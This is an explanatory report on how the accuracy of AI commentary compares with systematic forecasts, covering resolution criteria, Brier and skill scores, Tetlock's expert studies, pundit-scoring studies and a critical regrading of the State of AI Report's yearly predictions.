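# How reliable is informed commentary about AI, compared with systematic forecasts?

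## What counts as commentary, what counts as a forecast, and how both are scored

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) reach the public in two forms. Columnists, newsletter writers, reporters and company leaders describe in prose what they expect the technology to do in the next year or two. Forecasting panels, surveys and online platforms put similar questions to groups of people, collect numerical answers, and score them once the outcome is known. Commentators seldom put their predictions into numbers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complained that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts" when they introduced LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. To compare the reliability of commentary and forecasts, we first have to put them into a common form, and many of the tools for that come from weather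 forecasting.

### One claim in two forms

Suppose a columnist writes in January 2027, "Agents will transform office work this year." (An agent is an AI program that carries out instructions by itself.) A forecaster on the same subject might ask, "Will generative AI assist at least 10% of US work hours in the last quarter of 2027, according to the Real-Time Population Survey?" Generative AI produces text, images or code, and the survey is a quarterly online poll of working-age American adults.

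The forecaster's question has a quantity, a threshold, a deadline and a source. The column has only "this year", which can serve as a deadline. To score the column's claim, someone would have to choose a number for "transform" and decide whether "office work" covers everyone with a job or only people at desks. "Agents" is also narrower than what the survey measures, which is use of generative AI of any sort, including a worker having a chatbot tidy up an email.

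Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a blogger's call for questions about 2026, applies the same repair to a political question. It changes whether Congress will do a good job to whether its approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, and then to whether a particular newspaper's tracker will show that in its first update after the date. Verbs are a common source of ambiguity. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, "expanding" to London, which could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, events months apart.

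The choice of source can matter more than the choice of threshold. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys for late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau. About 41% of the labour force used generative AI at work, according to the Real-Time Population Survey. About 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, according to a survey of executives by the Atlanta branch of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. These figures can all be right because they count different things, and the Census figure gives every firm equal weight, whatever its size. An enthusiast and a sceptic could therefore each have cited a respectable survey without settling their disagreement.

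Even when a forecast names the survey that will settle it, the survey's wording can change. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services; from November it asked about any business function. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17% with the change of wording. Someone who had predicted in early 2025 that 15% of firms would be using AI by December would have been right because the question changed. The difficulty of a forecast also depends on the starting value. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the new series between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, so a forecast of "at least 20% within a year" would come true with almost no growth, while a forecast of 40% would require adoption to double.

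Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a predicted event happened, and they have to deal with all of this in advance. The forecasting platform Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, asks question writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source, think through borderline cases and say what happens if the source stops publishing. The guidelines also include a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock: whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does badly on this test because nobody has said how to tell one AI goal from another. Metaculus recommends breaking such a question into several narrow ones. For the columnist's claim, these might include the share of work hours, the share of firms, and the share of workers who use AI every day. The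 last is the subject of Metaculus' *What will the percent of US workers that use AI daily be*.

Making a claim precise enough to score can change its meaning, though. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that AI agents "may" start to work alongside employees that year and make a real difference to what companies produce. Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025) quoted him in full, under a headline without the "may". On Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, a user turned the sentence into a question, *Is Sam Altman right that we will see AI agents materially change* what firms produce by the end of that year. It would resolve yes if the usual news networks reported mass layoffs of knowledge workers and attributed them to AI, or if official statistics showed total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital together) growing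 by more than 5% across private non-farm business for some reason other than a recession or recovery.

Traders gave it 10%. But a handful of companies whose output had really changed would satisfy Altman's sentence without meeting either condition, so we would learn little from a "no" about whether he was right. Strictly, nothing could show him wrong, since he wrote "may". *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question misaligned when its wording departs from its intent in this way. The work-hours question has a milder version of the same problem, because hours can rise past 10% while offices go on much as before.

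### Between the column and the forecast

Informed commentary means opinion pieces, newsletters, interviews and news analysis by people who follow AI closely. It usually has no stated probabilities or fixed way to check its claims. A systematic forecast is a numerical prediction on a fixed question with a deadline, recorded in advance and scored afterwards. Many published predictions fall between the two.

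News reporting is similar to commentary. A reporter who writes that a company plans to release a model in the autumn gives an event and a rough date but usually no probability, and the expectation is often an unnamed source's rather than the reporter's.

Self-graded lists of predictions are much closer to forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, closes with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The next edition marks each one a hit, a partial or a miss. A partial might have the right event but the wrong size, or the right trend but the wrong company, and the report advises treating partials "with appropriate suspicion". Such lists lack a probability for each item and an outside judge.

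A bet has an opponent and money at stake, and its odds indicate how likely the bettor thinks the outcome is. Someone who stakes $300 to win $100 must think they have more than a 75% chance of winning to expect a profit. Accepting even odds shows only that they think the chance is above 50%. Having an opponent doesn't guarantee clear terms, however. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would sell cultured meat for under $100 a dish. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly sell" and even "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide.

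At the far end of the scale, panels and platforms ask many people the same fixed question and often report the median forecast, which has half the answers above it and half below. The answer to the LEAP panel's question on work hours, which Manifold also carries as *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, will come from a Federal Reserve study, or from a similar study chosen by a panel of experts if necessary. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 18%. A single number doesn't show how sure people are, so Murphy and colleagues also asked each expert for a 25th percentile, the value that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. The answer was 9%, which means a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%. Some panels also recruit superforecasters, people picked for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most of those in LEAP had finished a year in the top 2% of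 a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which works under the World Meteorological Organization, separates weather forecasts into those that give a single value, those that give probabilities, and those in words, such as a five-day outlook. For forecasts in words, it lists checks by eye and by category. A checker can likewise mark a columnist's sentence right or wrong, but can't score it as a probability forecast until somebody supplies a probability.

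### The Brier score

The hit rate is the share of predictions judged correct. It ignores how hard they were and how confident the author was. The Brier score deals with confidence. It is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of predictions, pᵢ the probability stated for prediction i, and oᵢ its outcome. Lower scores are better, from 0 for a perfect record to 1 for someone who is always certain and always wrong. Someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25, because the gap between probability and outcome is always 0.5 and the score squares it. Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His version added the squared gaps for "rain" and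 "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. The usual version today is half of that.

If a commentator makes ten claims and six come true, her hit rate is 60%, but her Brier score also depends on how confidently she stated each one.

| Stated confidence | Working | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on all ten | (6 × 0² + 4 × 1²) / 10 | 0.40 |
| 50% on all ten | (10 × 0.5²) / 10 | 0.25 |
| 60% on all ten | (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 | 0.24 |
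| 80% on five (four come true), 40% on five (two come true) | (4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 10 | 0.20 |

Her claims score much worse than a constant 50% forecast if she states them as certainties, and slightly better if she gives each one 60%. If she gives all ten claims the same probability p, her score is 0.24 + (p − 0.6)². She therefore scores 0.24 at 60%, 0.25 at 70%, which is the same as at 50%, and 0.33 at 90%.

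A columnist who writes "will" probably doesn't mean 100%, but a reader can't tell whether she means 60% or 95%, and the score mostly measures that difference.

Forecasters like this score because, by the same algebra, it rewards honest forecasts. If you believe an event has probability q and announce p, your expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. Announcing a probability more extreme or more cautious than you believe therefore worsens your score on average. Brier remarked that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them.

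Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches frequency. If a commentator is well calibrated, claims she gives 70% come true about 70% of the time. The forecasts in the last two rows of the table are perfectly calibrated, but those in the bottom row score better because the commentator could tell her likelier claims from her less likely ones. *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book of that name, calls this ability discrimination, and calls someone who is perfectly calibrated but has very little of it a fence-sitter.

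Forecasters can also have the opposite problem, ranking events sensibly but giving them the wrong probabilities. Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast was under 20%, and half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasters were far too sure of the wet days, which they could partly correct by adjusting their stated probabilities. Finding such a pattern takes a fair number of forecasts, and telling two people's records apart usually takes more than a columnist makes in a year.

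### Hit rate and skill

A low Brier score doesn't necessarily show skill. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, someone who forecasts a 2% chance of rain every morning will score about 0.02 without any insight. A more useful measure is how much a forecast improves on a simple baseline like this one.

The usual baseline for weather forecasts is the base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind happen in a given period. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A person who couldn't tell one occasion from another would do best to say 30% each time, for a score of 0.21 on today's scale. The actual forecasts scored 0.095. Wilson, in *Verification of probability and ensemble forecasts*, a set of teaching slides from Environment Canada, distinguishes accuracy, measured by the Brier score, from skill, measured by the Brier skill score. The skill score is 1 minus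 the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's, here 1 − 0.095/0.21, or about 0.55. A skill score of zero means the forecasts were no better than the baseline, and a negative score means they were worse.

Many AI questions concern a quantity that is already changing, which allows two other automatic forecasts. The no-change baseline keeps the quantity at its current level, and trend extrapolation continues the measured trend at its current rate. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI grew from 4.1% in the second half of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The no-change forecast for the end of 2027 is therefore 6.3%. A straight line through the two figures reaches a little over 8%, and steady percentage growth reaches something over 9%. The forecaster's threshold of 10% is above all three, so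 a person who confidently said yes and turned out right would have seen something that the trend did not show. If the threshold were 7%, she could have reached the same answer just by extending the trend.

Hit rates are misleading because they don't account for how often a simple baseline would also be right. For decades, a columnist could safely predict every January that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that matches people at nearly all mental work, would not arrive that year. Ten such predictions would all have been correct but shown no skill, since anyone who assumed that nothing would change would have been right just as often.

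A commentator who predicts named acquisitions within twelve months can have a low hit rate and still show skill. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of plausible pairings of buyer and target lead to a deal within a year, and that three of the ten pairings she names do. Her hit rate is only 30%, but that is six times the base rate. If she had given each pairing a 30% chance, her Brier score would be 0.21, where lower is better. Someone who gave each 5% would score 0.27, so her skill score relative to that forecast would be about 0.23. If she had said each deal "will" happen, and we read that as certainty, her overconfidence would raise her Brier score to 0.70 and hide her skill at picking likely deals.

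The State of AI Report makes this argument about its own predictions, noting that most are low base-rate events and that "predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing". The argument is obviously self-interested, but the arithmetic supports it. However, without a probability on each prediction, readers can't work out how much allowance to make for its difficulty.

Every score also depends on which predictions are counted. A selection effect is the distortion that results when those predictions are not typical of the ones made. Commentators will seem less accurate than they are if a critic collects only their worst predictions, and more accurate if an admirer remembers only their best. Authors who grade themselves also chose what to predict. Forecasting platforms have a selection effect too, because they favour questions that a published figure can settle, and such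 figures don't capture much of what a columnist means by "transform".

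## Studies of political and television pundits

Most researchers who have scored commentators chose political ones. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the clairvoyant test, questioned experts in private for almost twenty years. Others scored predictions from newspaper columns and television transcripts. None of them looked at AI, so their results apply to AI commentary only as far as it resembles political commentary. People word their claims similarly in both fields, and editors and producers choose whom to feature in similar ways. The subjects differ more, since governments and borders usually change little from one year to the next, while many measures of AI change considerably.

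### Tetlock's experts and the chimpanzee

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends". They typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years of experience, according to a summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, his 2005 book on the project. His questions had three possible outcomes. For example, a country's economic growth could be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes, so seven points meant a probability of 70%.

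Accounts of the book disagree about how many predictions he collected. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, give 82,361 forecasts. Metaxas and Leigh (2013), in *The Predictive Power of Political Pundits*, give 27,450 judgments. The first figure is almost exactly three times the second, so the second probably counts questions answered and the first counts three probabilities for each. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, give about 29,000, which matches neither count.

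Louis Menand, who reviewed the book for the *New Yorker*, concluded that people who study the world for a living are "poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys". Tetlock compared them with an imaginary chimpanzee that gives all three outcomes an equal chance, which is a much better strategy than throwing darts. Equal chances always give a squared error of 0.22, averaged over the three probabilities. A chimpanzee that threw a dart and was certain of whatever it hit would be right a third of the time and have an average squared error of 0.44.

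According to Metaxas and Leigh's summary, the experts came out slightly ahead of the equal-chances chimpanzee overall. Menand's remark is therefore too harsh on the average expert, though it describes many of the individual results. Tschoegl and Armstrong note that the forecasters frequently did worse than equal chances when Tetlock divided outcomes into better, same and worse. The experts did better than the chimpanzee on discrimination and worse on calibration, partly because of arithmetic. Exactly one of the three outcomes happens each time, so a third of all the outcomes come true. The chimpanzee gives every outcome a one-in-three chance, so its calibration is perfect, but it has no discrimination because it never rates one outcome likelier than another.

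Tetlock's experts beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates but did no better than "dilettantes", professionals answering questions outside their own field. Simple rules that extend the recent past into the future beat the experts, and more elaborate statistical models beat them by far more, as Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. According to a chapter-by-chapter summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, though, the average forecaster beat or matched some of the simpler rules. Knowledge seems to have helped only up to roughly the level of a well-informed professional. Tetlock saw no reason to think that distinguished academics read an emerging situation better than journalists do, according to a passage of Menand's review in The Scholar's Stage's *The Limits of Expertise*.

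There are exceptions. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5 to 25 years. Specialists had predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists.

Tetlock regards overconfidence as the book's main finding. In 2017 he told Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school radio programme, that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, that pattern gives a Brier score of 0.25 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2²), the same as always saying 50%. Giving the same claims 70% would have earned a better score of 0.21, so the experts' overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of what they knew.

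They also overestimated the probability that the status quo would change, and specialists did this more than dilettantes. This finding may not apply to AI, where many quantities are already rising, so a commentator who expects those trends to continue is predicting change. In the same interview, Tetlock said that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had asked about controversial matters, and so hadn't shown that experts were overconfident about the core findings of their fields. In a later Econlib post, he argued that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for the chimpanzee, which stood for random guessing. Tetlock had deliberately avoided "dumb questions", which experts would presumably have got right, and someone had already reduced the future to three plausible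 outcomes for the chimpanzee to choose from. *The trouble with experts* (2010) likewise argues that Tetlock's methods undervalue expert opinion, because experts have information that matters for policy even when they disagree. These arguments defend expertise well but commentary less so, because columnists seldom write about what every specialist already accepts.

### Hedgehogs, foxes and fame

The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their years of experience or political ideology. Using labels borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, from "foxes", who know many little things, draw on several traditions and tolerate contradictions. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, although even they didn't beat the statistical models. Metaxas and Leigh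 point out that nobody else can check how Tetlock sorted people, because he had promised them anonymity.

Hedgehogs adjusted their beliefs much less after wrong forecasts than after right ones, while foxes adjusted theirs about equally in both cases. Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. When a forecast turned out wrong, foxes moved 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%. When a forecast turned out right, foxes moved 60% and hedgehogs 80%. Hedgehogs explained failures away by saying that the event had almost happened, that it would still happen, or that theirs had been the right mistake to make.

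Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that hedgehogs predicted less accurately in their own fields than outside them, while foxes predicted more accurately in their own fields. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock attributes the hedgehogs' result to their using what they knew selectively to justify more and more extreme predictions. If the same holds for AI, technical knowledge does not protect commentators from poor predictions when they fit every new model into a single story, whether of imminent superintelligence or an imminent crash.

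Hedgehogs do make some of the most impressive predictions. Tetlock's example is Winston Churchill, who saw very early how dangerous Nazi Germany was but also compared Gandhi to Hitler. People remember only that he was right about Germany. Tetlock tried giving extra credit for bold predictions that came true, but no reasonable amount made up for the bold ones that failed. But when he asked foxes to imagine many detailed scenarios, they found each one plausible, and their probabilities added up to well over 100%.

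Tetlock found no relationship between experts' accuracy and their fame, measured by Google hits, according to Metaxas and Leigh, although people often cite him as having shown that famous pundits are less accurate. He did report that experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues", in the words that Menand quotes. In its best-known line on the subject, Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* describes a "perversely inverse relationship" between his indicators of good judgment and a quality the media look for, the tenacity that makes a good pundit. These findings give readers reason to discount the certainty of a prominent expert's claim, but not to think the claim itself less likely to be true than an obscure expert's.

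The media have clear incentives to select for confidence. Tetlock imagines a producer choosing between two guests. One is sure that fundamentalists will soon stage a coup in Saudi Arabia and tells a good story about why. The other lists the forces on each side and concludes that probably not much will change. Talk shows also like to set a liberal hedgehog against a conservative one. Selecting guests in these ways would distort what viewers hear even if every expert were honest and well informed. Suppose ten experts' estimates of the chance of some event range from 30% to 70% and average 50%, which is the true chance. A producer who always books the expert with the highest estimate will broadcast 70%.

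Some evidence links reliance on a single theory to greater certainty. Kozlowski and Van Gunten's *Are economists overconfident* examined a regular survey of 51 economists at leading American universities. Those whose answers followed an ideological pattern were more certain than the others, but only on topics close to the dispute between free markets and government intervention.

Tschoegl and Armstrong think hedgehogs are still useful. Tschoegl had worked in Tokyo as an economist, and his clients, who were fund managers, wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. He sums up their habits in a rule of thumb, which is to talk to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, and average the six forecasts. Reading only one of the extremes does a lot of harm, but including both does little, because the average of Tetlock's hedgehogs was close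 to the average of his foxes.

### Columnists and talk-show guests in the 2008 election

Tetlock's experts answered a researcher's questions in private. They may have been more careful than a columnist on deadline, or less careful because nobody could hold a wrong answer against them. In 2011, Donaldson, Doubleday and three other students at Hamilton College published *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air*, a study of what commentators had said in public. They started with 56 widely read columnists and regular guests on three Sunday talk shows, drew names at random, and replaced anyone who had made fewer than five testable predictions. The final sample was 26 people, several of them politicians. For each person, the students reviewed up to about 20 columns or appearances from September 2007 to December 2008.

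Two students coded each commentator separately and then agreed on a list of predictions. They used a dictionary of phrases to convert the wording of each prediction into a number, from 1 for "will not happen" to 5 for "will happen", with 3 for a hedge. "Will" and "won't" were much more common than "probably", but the main score ignored how certain the wording was. A commentator gained a point for leaning the right way, lost one for leaning the wrong way and got nothing for a hedge. The students divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten. Paul Krugman, the *New York Times* columnist, had 15 right, 1 wrong and 1 hedged, so he scored (15 − 1)/17 × 10, or 8.2. Cal Thomas, a conservative columnist, had 1 right and 14 wrong, and scored −8.7.

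Hamilton College said in a press release that nine of the 26 could predict more accurately than a coin flip. In the paper, six did significantly better than a coin, four did significantly worse, and the other 16 were not significantly different from one. The paper's table of individual results confirms the six: Krugman, Maureen Dowd, Ed Rendell, Chuck Schumer, Nancy Pelosi and Hank Paulson. Nine people scored above 5, which the students labelled "good", but three of them (David Brooks, Eugene Robinson and Kathleen Parker) did not do significantly better than a coin.

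The result depends heavily on hedges, which the test counts as failures. George Will had 18 predictions right, 14 wrong and 16 hedged. The paper rates him significantly worse than a coin, although he was right more often than wrong when he took a side. The students also used the probability of getting exactly that many right. The standard test uses the probability of a result at least as extreme, and by that measure his score narrowly misses significance. The tallies for all 26 people add up to 436 predictions, somewhat fewer than the 472 in the press release, with 229 right, 130 wrong and 77 hedged. That is 53% right if hedges count as failures and 64% if they are left out. Without the hedges, nine people beat the coin and two lose to it. The press release gives the same figures, which may or may not be a coincidence.

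So the students' summary of their results, "no better than a coin flip", is partly a product of the scoring. But 64% doesn't show much skill either, because it's easy to do better than a coin flip when the predictions are likely to come true. One of Brooks's successes was predicting that the government would put some oversight of the economy in place after a financial crisis. The students say that many of the top scorers made obvious predictions, but they didn't estimate how often such predictions come true.

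The sample of 436 predictions is also smaller than it appears, because it covers one election season and about two thirds of the predictions concerned the election. Senator Lindsey Graham, a friend and adviser of the losing candidate, John McCain, got 27 of his 41 wrong, largely because he repeatedly predicted, in different forms, that McCain would win. Rendell, a Democratic governor, scored well because his party did well in the election. The test treats each of these statements as a separate coin toss, even though many depended on the same result. Liberals still scored better when the students removed predictions about the November vote, but the students doubted that this would hold in other years. The heads of AI companies are in a position much like Graham's and Rendell's, since they repeatedly predict an outcome they have an interest in. In a good year for the industry, they will look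 farsighted.

The students also looked at conditional predictions, of the form "if A happens, then B will". They dropped those in which A never happened, since nobody can tell whether B would have followed. The rest were somewhat more likely to be wrong than other predictions. The paper's suggested explanation, that a conditional needs two things to go right, can't be the reason, because the students kept only the cases in which A had happened. The effect may also be due to chance, since they tested 30 characteristics at once, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would look significant even if none mattered. A commentator who makes many conditional predictions will have a shorter track record than her output suggests, because many of them can't be scored.

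### Thirty-two hours of Australian television

Metaxas and Leigh (who was then a member of the Australian parliament) did a similar study of two Sunday political programmes, *Insiders* and *Meet the Press*. They read the transcripts for the three months before the 2007 and 2010 elections, looking for predictions that later events could prove wrong. They found 20 in about 32 hours of television and judged 13 correct.

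Thirteen of the 20 predictions were right, or 65%, which is close to the American figure without hedges. With so few predictions, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 40% and 85%, and someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right about 13% of the time. Accuracy also differed greatly between the two programmes. *Insiders*, whose panellists were mainly journalists, had 12 right out of 15, while *Meet the Press* had 1 right out of 5. Four of those five came from party strategists who predicted only good news for their own side. Metaxas and Leigh report that Nate Silver had earlier checked *The McLaughlin Group*, an American panel show that ended with predictions, and found equal numbers right and wrong.

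Six of the 15 *Insiders* predictions were about the date of the election, and they show how a hit rate penalises precision. George Megalogenis said in June 2010 that he expected "August or September", which the study counted as right. Andrew Bolt's guess of August 28 was more informative, but it was counted as wrong because the election was a week earlier. The study also graded each prediction as easy, medium or hard, based on the researchers' own judgment, but the grade didn't affect the count.

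The pundits mostly avoided making predictions. The transcripts are full of "maybe", "could be" and "wait and see". One panellist advised viewers to "watch Canning", a parliamentary seat where Labor had chosen a well-known candidate. She lost, but gained votes while her party was losing them across the state, so it was unclear whether he had been right. Paul Kelly, who appeared more than anyone else, correctly predicted that John Howard would lead his side into the 2007 election. A week later he repeated this, but added that nobody could rule out something happening.

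Metaxas and Leigh regard this as fox-like behaviour, and perhaps a reasonable response to an uncertain subject. Their finding seems to contradict that of the American students, who found that pundits often used "will" and "won't". But the students counted hedged statements in their total, while Metaxas and Leigh excluded any statement that could not be falsified. A pundit who qualifies nearly everything will therefore look evasive in the American study and barely appear in the Australian one. Anyone who checks AI commentary will face the same selection effect, because a score based on the few checkable sentences is weak evidence about the rest of what the commentator wrote.

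### The forecasting tournaments

The studies above measured how experts and pundits ordinarily perform. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the 2005 project was not designed to draw out anyone's best performance, since it had no competition and no public winners. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a tournament that had both. Five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions about world affairs, such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea or changes of leader in Zimbabwe, and the winner was decided by Brier score.

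The Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Its best method of combining forecasts was 60% more accurate than the simple average of a control group whose members worked alone and without training, and 40% more accurate than the other teams. The researchers had randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions, so they could estimate what helped. Training people to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10%. Working in teams or trading in a prediction market improved it by roughly another 10% over working alone. The largest gain, 35% over a simple average, came from how the researchers combined the forecasts.

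The project's pooling method made the average forecast more extreme. If several people each put an event at 70%, and each has partly different reasons, their combined evidence justifies a probability above 70%. The method converted probabilities into log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and moved them further from zero. Doubling the log odds, for example, turns 70% into 84%. A talk show that books the most confident guest also presents a more extreme forecast than the average, but that forecast leaves out everyone else's evidence.

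Superforecasters came out of this tournament. Each year the project gave its top 2% of forecasters that title and put them into elite teams. These forecasters didn't slip back towards the average, although several experts whom the researchers consulted had expected the move to fail because people at the top of any ranking have usually been lucky. In the second year, five teams of twelve people beat the accuracy target that IARPA had set for the fourth year. Tetlock and colleagues leave open how much of this success came from ability and how much from the title and from working with other good forecasters.

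The project's forecasters showed almost none of the overconfidence that was the main fault of the experts in the 2005 book, and were about as well calibrated as weather forecasters. They may have been better judges to begin with, but they were also answering a different kind of question. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that most questions concerned events less than a year away, and that the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. The forecasters could also revise their numbers as news came in, while a columnist's prediction for the coming year stays as written in January. Tetlock and colleagues found that 86.2% of daily forecasts were on the right side of 50%, but that figure includes the days just before a deadline, when the answer was often obvious.

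## Yearly predictions that AI commentators grade themselves

Some AI commentators publish a list of predictions every year and decide a year later which ones came true, whereas forecasters in the IARPA tournament didn't choose the questions or decide the answers. Even an honest commentator can end up with a flattering score, because a loosely worded prediction fits many outcomes, a near miss can earn partial credit, and a prediction that nothing dramatic will happen is usually right.

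The State of AI Report mostly predicts that things will happen, while the sceptics Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, mostly predict that they won't. A hit rate of 50% could therefore be respectable for the report but poor for the sceptics.

### The State of AI Report's 69 predictions

The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists all 69 predictions that its authors made from 2018 to 2025 and have since graded, with a one-line reason for each grade. They graded 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit.

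| Year of prediction | Hits | Partials | Misses | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 69% |
| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 45% |

Changing one hit to a miss would lower any year's score by at least 10 percentage points, so the differences between years mean little. Even the overall hit rate has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

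Five of the ten 2025 predictions were graded partly right, compared with only eight of the previous 59. Several of the five joined two events. One was that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway elections. Another was that a film made with AI would win over audiences and cause a backlash. A third was that President Trump would issue an order against state AI laws and the Supreme Court would strike it down. In each case, roughly one half happened and the other didn't, or hadn't yet. The commentators graded the data-centre prediction before the November elections that would settle it. A joined prediction is harder to get fully right than either of its halves, but under this system it can earn half credit for the easier one.

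The State of AI Report breaks down its scores by topic for predictions made up to 2024. With half credit, its predictions scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. The report concludes that its authors are better at predicting what the technology and its builders will do than what dealmakers and governments will do within a year. The evidence for this is thin, because geopolitics and investment had only four predictions each, and predictions about policy, which also involves governments, scored 67%. Adding the 2025 predictions lowers industry to 68% and raises geopolitics to 43%.

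They also say that their missed predictions were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion to train a single model. That was also a miss at the time, but they say it has since come true.

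Tetlock's hedgehogs also explained their failures by saying that the event would still happen, although the State of AI Report at least counts its own as misses. It is also hard to disprove that a miss was only bad timing. An event that doesn't happen within the predicted year may still happen later, so the number of misses that look like bad timing can only grow. A few of the report's predictions were plainly wrong about direction. In 2024 it predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but investment roughly doubled to $3 billion.

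### How a stricter reader would grade them

The State of AI Report's rule is to grade a prediction as a partial if the result approached a threshold without crossing it, but the report hasn't always followed this rule. In 2021 it predicted that a small model would match the best score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The best score was 90.88%, from a model with 2.44 billion parameters. Google's MaxViT then scored 89.53% with 475 million, about a fifth as many. MaxViT missed both conditions, but the report counts the prediction as a hit because the model "almost matched" the larger one.

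The 2020 prediction of the first model with 10 trillion parameters was also graded as correct, because Microsoft demonstrated the training of models with up to 32 trillion. Showing that software can handle a model of that size is much easier than training one until it is useful. A 2023 prediction was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. It was graded as correct because one song had "already" done this and another had reached number 27 in Germany.

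Their 2025 prediction about China is more defensible. They said that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard", such as LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place on LMArena's web development board, which satisfies the wording. But many readers would have taken the prediction to mean that a Chinese model would be the best overall, and the authors acknowledge that Kimi K3 was not, so a stricter reader would grade the prediction as only partly correct.

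Two more hits look like partials. The first was that AI agents using a certain kind of neural network would surpass humans in rich game environments. The authors marked it as a hit because two systems had made "progress in this direction". The second was that a large AI company would buy a maker of chips for running AI models. According to a note beside the verdict, the 2024 edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", although the authors say elsewhere that they never edit a prediction after publishing it.

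They were also inconsistent in grading predictions of events that hadn't happened. They gave themselves a partial for predicting an investigation into the misuse of AI in the 2024 US election, because there was "still time". But they described the $1 billion training run, from the same year's list, as "not quite yet" and graded it a miss. At least one grade was too harsh. In 2022 they predicted that Nvidia would announce a strategic relationship with an organisation working on AGI, and they gave themselves only a partial because Nvidia had invested in several.

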